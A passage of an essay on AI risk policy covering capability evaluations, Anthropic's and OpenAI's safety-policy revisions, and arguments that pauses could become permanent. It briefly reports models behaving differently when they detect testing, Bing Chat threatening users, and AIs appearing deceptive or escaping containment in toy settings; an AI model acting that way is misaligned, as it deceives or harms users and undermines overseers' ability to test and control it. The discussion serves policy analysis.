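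But AI had advanced before anyone could use the answer. Participants in the eight-week trial gained access to OpenAI's new GPT-5 only on August 7 and to Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1 only on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

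Software skills should be easier to measure than biological ones, since a computer can check whether a program works. Yet even the software tests have become too easy for the models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Evaluators can find the limit of a model's ability only with tasks it fails, and METR was running out of such tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) reported in March that none took more than 30 hours.

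METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee points out, nobody could therefore tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. A government whose trigger was a 40-hour horizon could not have reliably known whether a model had reached it.

METR did not add much longer and more open-ended tasks until November, six months after its warning. Even then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgment and have no automatic test of success. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America reported that the researchers found none of the designs useful. That is reassuring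 about the models' present abilities, but this kind of scoring takes experts' time, which makes frequent testing harder.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. A test may therefore miss a dangerous ability.

### How much evidence to demand

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Governments have to choose a policy in the meantime, and their choice will largely depend on how much evidence they demand.

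Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. In early 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side win a lawsuit.

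This can leave a gap in the evidence even if everyone is honest. An engineer can follow the lawyer's advice, the company can publish only what the law requires, and a legislator can then say truthfully that there is little evidence of harm. Researchers who do publish tend to study what is easy to measure. They can test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements much more easily than they can trace its effects on a whole society.

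A good safety record can mislead people. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes were part of the reason engineers neglected warnings before the tenth launch.

Their historical cases are less innocent, because they involve people who cited a lack of evidence to argue against action. In 1965, as Congress considered the dangers of smoking, a cancer doctor testified that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues remove the subjects from both statements, print them beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. They also quote S. J. Green, who ran research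 at British American Tobacco and helped its campaign of delay before he broke with the company. Green concluded that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The similarity in wording proves less than it seems to. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more proof were ignoring evidence that existed. For AI and biological weapons, the largest public trial found no clear effect, so someone who asks for better evidence may be right that the existing evidence is weak. The ozone layer is a closer parallel. According to a history that Casper and colleagues quote, scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

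Casper and colleagues list 15 kinds of rule that governments could adopt now to produce the missing evidence, including registration of advanced models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments. They surveyed Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2025 and found that none fully required the independent assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence.

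Reporting rules would expose information that companies keep to themselves, but would do less to produce information that nobody has. In May 2025, such a rule could have made Anthropic disclose everything it knew about Opus 4 and biological weapons, but Anthropic itself was unsure of the risk.

People disagree most about what should happen then. One critic with a background in risk management charges that company safety policies let developers proceed when they are uncertain about the risk. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to show that the chance of a serious accident is acceptably low, and it can't do that by saying "we don't know." An AI developer can carry on without knowing the risk if its policy requires action only after a model has demonstrated a dangerous capability.

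The charge is only partly fair to Anthropic, which released Opus 4 but added safeguards because it was uncertain about the model. It applies better to the industry as a whole, because Anthropic's doubts gave companies without a similar commitment no reason to change what they were doing.

People who want stronger evidence before governments act have a serious reply. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His firm invests in technology companies, but that doesn't make him wrong. Acting on weak evidence also harms people, who are harder to identify than the victims of an attack. They include a student who can't get an answer about an ordinary virus and a patient whose treatment is delayed because a filter slowed the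 laboratory working on it.

Expert opinion is an uncertain guide when evidence is thin. The forecasters in the companion study to the trial by Hong and colleagues expected AI to more than double the share of novices who completed the central tasks. If a government had banned AI models from helping with laboratory biology in 2025 because of that forecast, it would have taken a useful tool away from many people to prevent an effect that the trial then did not find. Officials would also have lost some credibility and found it harder to win support for the next warning, which might concern a much more capable model.

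Critics of deferral can answer that the two mistakes are unequal, because a government can lift a needless ban but can't undo a pandemic. That is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden. Anthropic's statement that it can't rule out a danger is reason enough for filters that block a narrow range of questions, and Casper and colleagues would add that it is reason enough to require reports. It is a much weaker reason for a national ban on training. But the measures that need the strongest evidence also take the longest to put in place, so a government that waits for a convincing case for a ban may then need two more years to introduce the ban.

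## Why commitments weaken as the trigger comes near

Even clear, early evidence is useless if the people who promised to act on it no longer want to. A company that promises to stop at some future level of capability immediately gains trust from employees, investors and lawmakers. It doesn't have to give anything up until a model reaches that level, and by then it may have much more revenue to lose and rivals close behind it.

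Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best policy to promise today may no longer be the best choice when the promise falls due. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there can announce that it won't pay for flood defenses. But once people live there, protecting them is the better choice. Everyone can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the announcement, even if it is sincere. People therefore build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the defenses.

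A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. If rivals believed it, some might make the same promise, and each company would then lose less by pausing. If they doubt it, they keep racing. When the trigger arrives, the company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, so the rivals' doubt has helped create an apparent reason for breaking the promise.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are hard to change quickly, and suggested that new ones might take effect only after two years. Anthropic's safety policy has much weaker protection against quick changes. The board must approve any change, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

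### Reinterpreting, redefining and dropping

Whoever controls a trigger can avoid acting on it by judging that the evidence falls short of the threshold, moving the threshold, or abandoning the promised action. Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than most companies, and its record contains possible examples of all three.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Evaluators who wanted to avoid the obligation could have reached the same verdict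 as honest ones. The verdict mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway.

Anthropic has also moved thresholds. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first set required the stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard so that those protections didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk of biological misuse.

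These explanations may be correct, and not all of the changes weakened the policy. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for state weapons programs in 2025. But a company can publish the same revision whether it has learned that a threshold was too strict or finds the threshold inconvenient.

### From the 2023 policy to version 3.0

Anthropic's February 24, 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company dropping the action it had committed to take. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

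The promise always had exceptions. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer might continue past its limits if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to admit that its work was no longer safe and keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organization GovAI, traces how Anthropic's escape clause became broader. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall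 risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general promise to pause. The strongest safeguards, including security against theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started with strong future safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals did not follow. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

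In the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a deferral critic would most want one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

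Anthropic has already revised the threshold for these promises twice. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically while overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. This definition is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could take over much of the research before Anthropic had to act. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost would still meet the threshold regardless of overall progress.

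In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and they must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological misuse and promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival had adopted at a similar cost.

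Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results, such as those on biological weapons, had weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the next levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent, so it dropped the promise openly.

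### Karnofsky's account from inside

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting, defends the result in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Despite his personal ties to the company, his essay contains some of the best evidence for the deferral critique.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the security those thresholds required in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, for what he considered little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable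 judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A company with a conditional strategy doesn't have to break its promise if it can persuade itself that the condition hasn't been met. This is how time inconsistency would affect the strategy in practice. A harsher consequence makes the promise sound stronger, but it also gives the people who interpret the tests more reason to conclude that the condition hasn't been met.

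Karnofsky wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says voluntary pauses were never a core goal. He argues that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but doubts anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

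He also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner may go faster chasing a personal record than a world record. His main example is Anthropic's effort to stop users from tricking its models into helping with biological weapons. This required filters that many departments had to work on together, and he believes they wouldn't have done so without the policy. But the goals for the next level seemed so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope for more time.

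The early results of the new approach give him some support. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system. A much less demanding goal was to launch research projects on unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic had done so by April 2, but launching a project does not make a model secure. Anthropic set both goals and judged whether it had met them.

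Achievable goals give a company less reason to misread its tests. But the company can't show that its models are safe by meeting those goals, since it chose them partly because they were achievable. Karnofsky agrees that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

### What the critics say Anthropic owes

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. He still thinks it broke commitments people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonorable. Mowshowitz replies that the prospect of that reaction was what enforced the policy, because a company has no reason to keep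 an inconvenient promise if nobody minds when it breaks one.

In comments on Karnofsky's essay, Habryka complains about what Anthropic's employees told people. He writes that they assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger answers that he was describing what the text said and never claimed that it wouldn't change. Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then shares them after invoking a clause that lets it rewrite its privacy policy.

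Habryka has the stronger argument in this exchange, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, largely agrees with him. Thomas prefers the new policy but says that he and many colleagues presented the early versions as more ironclad than they were, and that this was poor judgment. The criticism applies less to Karnofsky, who discussed escape clauses publicly before he joined the company and who, Habryka says, has been consistent.

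The critics don't demand that Anthropic keep its old promise. Habryka calls the policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, though he would also like it to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause. He argues that someone who breaks a promise for good reasons still owes something to the people who relied on it.

Williams and Freund viewed the revision negatively at first but became more positive. They consider three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they think less was lost than the headlines suggested, and they value the new information about models in internal use.

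They also worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a dangerous model, because publishing a report that admits high risk attracts far less attention than breaking a promise. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies and may drop their own promises without publishing such reports. They think Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring the board's approval before it releases very capable models. Keeping these promises would require little sacrifice, so they would be less vulnerable to time inconsistency than a promise to stop.

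Williams and Freund add that if no company can afford to act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It has since done more, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), these principles include giving regulators the power to block both the release and the internal training of models that pose unacceptable risks. A month earlier, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin had criticized a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Calvin thought the bill would override important state laws and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model.

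Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt the company. Anthropic has since come closer to such a pause. Mathur reports that it postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart.

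The delay shows that a company may hold back without a binding promise, but it doesn't replace such a promise, because rivals and governments could not have counted on it beforehand. The revised policy also appears to still have working triggers. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, shortly before the company's planned stock market listing.

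### OpenAI's declared thresholds

Companies do not always explain away inconvenient evidence. OpenAI has several times treated a model as having reached a threshold. Its Preparedness Framework (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability. In July 2025, it applied that rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and in February 2026 it applied the rating for cyberattacks to GPT-5.3-Codex. Both times it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it applied the rating as a precaution and released the model with added safeguards.

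These decisions count against the simplest version of the deferral critique, because OpenAI chose caution when it was unsure. But a "High" rating did not stop it from selling the model. The cases show that a company will declare a trigger reached when the promised action does not burden it much. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if the promised action would keep a product off the market.

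The next level, "Critical", is a harder test because it also requires adequate safeguards during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. On September 1 it declared that the model had reached it, and on September 3 it began a limited release. Admitting this invited scrutiny that OpenAI could have tried to avoid. Still, OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were adequate, and the rating restricted the release without preventing it.

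OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than matching the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026, just as its models reached the highest level and looser terms became most valuable to it.

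### Would the promises of 2020 have fired?

Chris Painter of METR worries that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. As a remedy, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online essay, proposes that we imagine the commitments someone might have written in 2020 and act as though we had made them.

The essay suggests pausing if an AI appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims, if it breaks out of containment in a toy example, or if it shows some ability to act as an agent. AI models have since done, or nearly done, all of these things. On this argument, developers should stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and developers have put them in place. Whether a model fully met each condition matters little, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

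The obvious objection is that someone who invents these conditions today knows which ones have come true, and nobody can check what a careful person would have written in 2020. Another author might have chosen to wait for an AI that could run a company unaided. People in 2020 also knew less about which abilities would be dangerous. "Some degree" of agency could describe a program that books restaurant tables. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its trigger for self-copying. If the company was right that the original level was harmless, holding it to the promise would have imposed costly safeguards without making anyone safer.

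A fairer version of the test would use only thresholds that people wrote down. For example, an outside evaluator could check Anthropic's newest models against AI R&D-4, the threshold it retired in February 2026. By October, Calvin was pointing out that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. That figure is a reason to check whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher, though it doesn't establish that it could. If Claude could, Anthropic would not necessarily have to pause, but it would have to explain what it had learned, since writing the threshold, that made crossing it acceptable.

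Another problem is that the essay would end the pause only once safety researchers agree. They disagree about a great deal, so the pause might never end.

### Did if-then commitments displace regulation?

Habryka thinks the damage goes beyond Anthropic. He says that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow it down directly and asking companies and governments to promise to act later. Most of their effort went into the second plan, including the growth of METR and Apollo, another organization that tests models. The tests were supposed to supply the conditions for the actions set out in company policies. In his comments on Karnofsky's essay, Habryka concludes that "If-then commitments are dead" and urges people to work on regulation that takes effect immediately.

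Karnofsky draws nearly the opposite lesson. He accepts that political support for slowing AI fell short of his hopes, but says the campaign for an immediate pause has fared even worse. He adds that interest in testing came before if-then commitments and that testing is useful without them. Habryka replies that he had more than pauses in mind. He favors gradual measures and would also count the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties without waiting for a dangerous capability to appear.

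The legislative evidence is inconclusive. Habryka cites the liability provisions of California's SB 1047 as an example of the direct approach. But the bill's safety plans were much like the companies' own policies, and the governor vetoed the bill. Karnofsky can point to laws that passed in California and New York. They require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and company policies helped shape those requirements. Yet he concedes that no government has come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions, which was the most ambitious part of the idea.

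During the exchange, Habryka also lowered his estimate of how much effort had been diverted. He first suggested that most serious safety work had gone into if-then commitments or took its priorities from them. He later estimated that the policy accounted for perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic. That is still a lot of skilled labor, but many of those people built filters and improved security, which would have been useful under direct regulation too.

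The political harm is harder to measure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a conversation that Mowshowitz reproduces, accuses Anthropic and its staff of using these commitments to argue for a voluntary approach when governments were more willing to consider firm rules. If he is right, the commitments delayed regulation even though nobody intended them to. Thomas replies that the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. He sees one advantage in having tried them voluntarily first, because precise thresholds set years in advance turned out to work badly, and a company could abandon them far more easily than a legislature could have repealed them.

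## How a temporary restriction becomes permanent

Ratchet critics give several reasons to expect a legislature would fail to repeal an unneeded restriction on AI. A restriction could become permanent even if only one or two of these reasons applied.

### Triggers with no way back

The condition that triggers a capability-based restriction rarely passes, because capabilities rarely fall. A city can lift a drought ban on lawn watering once its reservoirs are full, but a developer that has built a model able to help novices make a biological weapon knows how to build another, and its next model will probably give them even more help. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. It may apply to two or three companies' best systems when legislators choose it and to ordinary office software a few years later.

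The restriction can still end for another reason. Better safeguards might make a capable model safe to release, or a better test might show that the first result was a false alarm. But someone has to look for that evidence and build a full case from it, and someone with authority has to accept it. A restriction can therefore be harder to end than to start, since one worrying test result can be enough to start it.

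Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, expects governments to extend a temporary moratorium by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many people's greatest fear is that an advanced AI will hide its intentions, and a system that passes every test might be hiding them well. He doubts that companies required to prove safety before release could do so within decades, unless researchers make an incredible breakthrough in understanding what happens inside a model.

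A long pause could also become more dangerous to end. Chips would keep getting cheaper, so developers could train much more powerful models when the pause ended than when it began. This stored-up potential is known as a compute overhang. According to Barnett, the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halved every two and a half years, the same money would buy four times as much computation after a five-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. Officials who foresaw the jump might extend the pause, which would make the jump larger.

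The argument about proof depends on a very strict standard. Aviation regulators ask for evidence that crashes will be extremely rare, not proof that an aircraft will never crash. One commenter on the essay, who favors a moratorium, argues that experts could find AI safe in specific situations and governments could allow it there. Another thinks a decades-long pause would be worthwhile if it gave even a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe.

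These are good answers if the rule contains the lower standard, but some advocates of a pause have not proposed such a rule. Bostrom points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration even though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

### Blame and vested interests

Even a careful and honest official has reason to leave a restriction on AI in place, because lifting it is a personal risk. If a terrorist then uses a newly released model, the official will have to explain the decision to legislators and to the victims' families. But if the official keeps the restriction and a cancer drug arrives five years late, nobody will know which patients would have lived.

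Economists have long made this complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the agency's history also shows how the pressure can reverse. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the FDA announced quicker procedures later that month. The people dying while they waited knew the delay affected them, and they had organized. AI companies are also organized and can pay lobbyists, whereas future patients who would benefit from a drug nobody has invented yet can't organize or pay lobbyists.

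An agency may also come to depend on the rules it enforces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must by law recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it bills them by the hour for reviewing their applications. This arrangement gives managers little financial reason to shorten the reviews.

Other people may have their own reasons to keep a restriction. Barnett warns that those who fear losing their jobs to AI, or who prefer the world as it is, could take over a pause that safety advocates meant to be short. A company that already has a license might also welcome a rule that keeps new rivals out.

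### What crises leave behind

The best-known account of how emergency powers last is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), economic historian Robert Higgs's history of the growth of American government. In a war or a depression, the government quickly takes on new powers. It gives up some of them when the crisis ends, then resumes growing from a higher level. Higgs calls this a ratchet only if the government ends up with more authority than it would have had at its earlier rate of growth, and the difference lasts. The Independent Institute, the book's current publisher, says successive crises wore away the traditional barriers to government's growth.

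New York City's rent control is an example of a temporary restriction that became permanent. The federal government froze rents there in 1943 to hold down wartime prices. After the war, tenants wanted to keep their low rents, and the state took over the program. A small number of apartments are still rent-controlled.

Higgs argues that governments in a crisis prefer measures whose costs are hard to see. A government that drafts soldiers can pay them less than it would have to pay volunteers, and the budget doesn't show the wages the draftees lose. The losses from a ban on training large AI models would be even harder to see, because they would be discoveries that never happened. Higgs also notes that agencies and legal precedents survive the crisis, but he thinks the change in people's beliefs matters more, because people who have lived under the new powers come to see them as normal.

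It is hard to tell how much crises contributed to the growth of government. In a discussion on the economics website Econlib (2014), one participant recalls that the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sweden as a counterexample, because it stayed out of both world wars and still developed a large government. The participant replies that the wars affected Sweden anyway, and that its government shrank only partly after 1945. Another points out that the United States adopted the constitutional amendment allowing an income tax just before the First World War. Crises may therefore speed up a trend that would have continued without them.

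Higgs's account gives ratchet critics a reason to prefer triggers agreed in advance. A government with no plan would probably write its AI rules just after a disaster, in a hurry and with little debate. Legislators who plan the response before a crisis have a chance to decide how the restrictions should end.

### Rules based on a wrong guess

A rule can do lasting harm without banning anything. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency". His big concern is that "we'll lock ourselves into some suboptimal dynamic" and so create the world we were trying to avoid.

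Ball's example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He thinks it might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, and that regulation might badly damage it, though he admits that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible. In his more technical example, future models might learn new skills either by keeping a huge amount of text available while they work or by permanently changing themselves. Models that change themselves would pose quite different risks, so rules written now for the first kind could be wrong for them.

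Ball has supported some AI rules, including SB 53, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. He backed it partly because he had concluded in 2024, from OpenAI's first reasoning model, that very capable systems were closer than he had thought. But he disliked the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and predicted that such thresholds would "age really poorly".

In a January post on Bluesky, Ball (2025) called American export controls on AI a case study in "how rules beget more rules". He was writing about a new rule that would have extended the controls to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May, shortly before companies had to comply, but left earlier chip controls in place. Buteau, in *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, notes that Ball's own biography now lists him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI, a company that gains from lighter regulation. Ball held these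 views before he worked there.

### How likely is an indefinite pause?

Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market and have no fixed, predictable end date. Such a pause need not last forever. He defines advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost of less than $25 per hour of thought.

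He describes three ways in which such a pause could come about:

- Governments could openly ban advanced AI, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did with nuclear power in 2011.
- They could regulate AI so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, which he compares to the treatment of nuclear power in the United States.

Barnett gives very little evidence for his estimate. He does not count how often moratoriums last or estimate how likely each route is. His essay names three moratoriums that ended quickly and three kinds that did not. If half of all AI moratoriums became indefinite, and no other route mattered, his range would imply a 20 to 100 percent chance that governments impose a moratorium. The estimate is best read as a claim that the possibility deserves attention. It also can't serve as the lock-in rate in the worked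 example, because it includes restrictions that might still be needed.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Two of them are ratchets. A brief moratorium could become a lasting ban without anyone formally making it permanent, or governments could build a system of control to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian. The others are different kinds of risk. For example, AI development might move to less careful countries, or an exemption for national security might push it into the military. Regulators might add paperwork that slows useful products without making anything safer. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to them. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of the 14.

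He also explains how a pause could continue even if everyone in charge meant to end it. People give extra weight to whatever is about to happen, like a swimmer who plans to go in but balks at the cold water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials expect lifting the pause to bring an immediate loss of 10, because of the danger, and a later gain of 15. They count anything in the future at half its value. If they lift the pause today, the loss of 10 outweighs a gain of 7.5. If they plan to lift it next year, the loss also lies in the future and counts as only 5, so the gain of 7.5 outweighs it. They schedule it for next year, but when the date arrives they face the same choice and postpone it again.

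Something similar could happen even if officials were perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they can personally accept a delay of decades, and by the time they no longer can, others have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

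For the same reason, he thinks the danger of permanence depends on who imposes the pause. The danger is lowest when a leading developer pauses by using up its own head start, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. This also limits how useful the pause can be, since he thinks any current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. An international ban carries the greatest danger, because under strict worldwide enforcement AI development could not continue anywhere. He suggests a smaller alternative in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

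The pauses that could provide the most time for safety work are therefore also the ones most likely to become permanent.

### What happened to earlier restrictions

Restrictions on other technologies provide the closest thing to a test of these arguments.

| Restriction | Trigger | Planned length | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons tests, 1958 | Fear of fallout and talks on a test ban | One year, renewable | Testing resumed in 1961; a 1963 treaty allowed only underground tests | Rivalry, then a limited agreement |
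| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A new way to combine genes | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | Largely lifted in 1975 | Safety rules that let work resume |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Laboratory accidents and altered flu viruses | Until a new policy | Lifted in 2017 | Adoption of the policy |
| The same research, 2025 | Renewed concern after Covid-19 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Continued past the deadline | No replacement policy in time |
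| German nuclear power, 2011 | The Fukushima accident | Three months | A full phase-out, completed in 2023 | Existing opposition to nuclear power |
| US nuclear power, from the 1970s | Public concern about accidents | None | Much higher costs and few new plants; reform orders in 2025 | Accumulating rules, but also weak demand |
| US trials of inheritable gene editing, 2015 | Experiments on human embryos | One year, renewable | Repeatedly renewed | Moral objections and unresolved dangers |

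Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, such as those that might spread antibiotic resistance. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. It took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and the scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

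A ratchet critic would predict the opposite. The scientists restricted only part of the field, and the experiments they still allowed provided evidence for loosening the rules.

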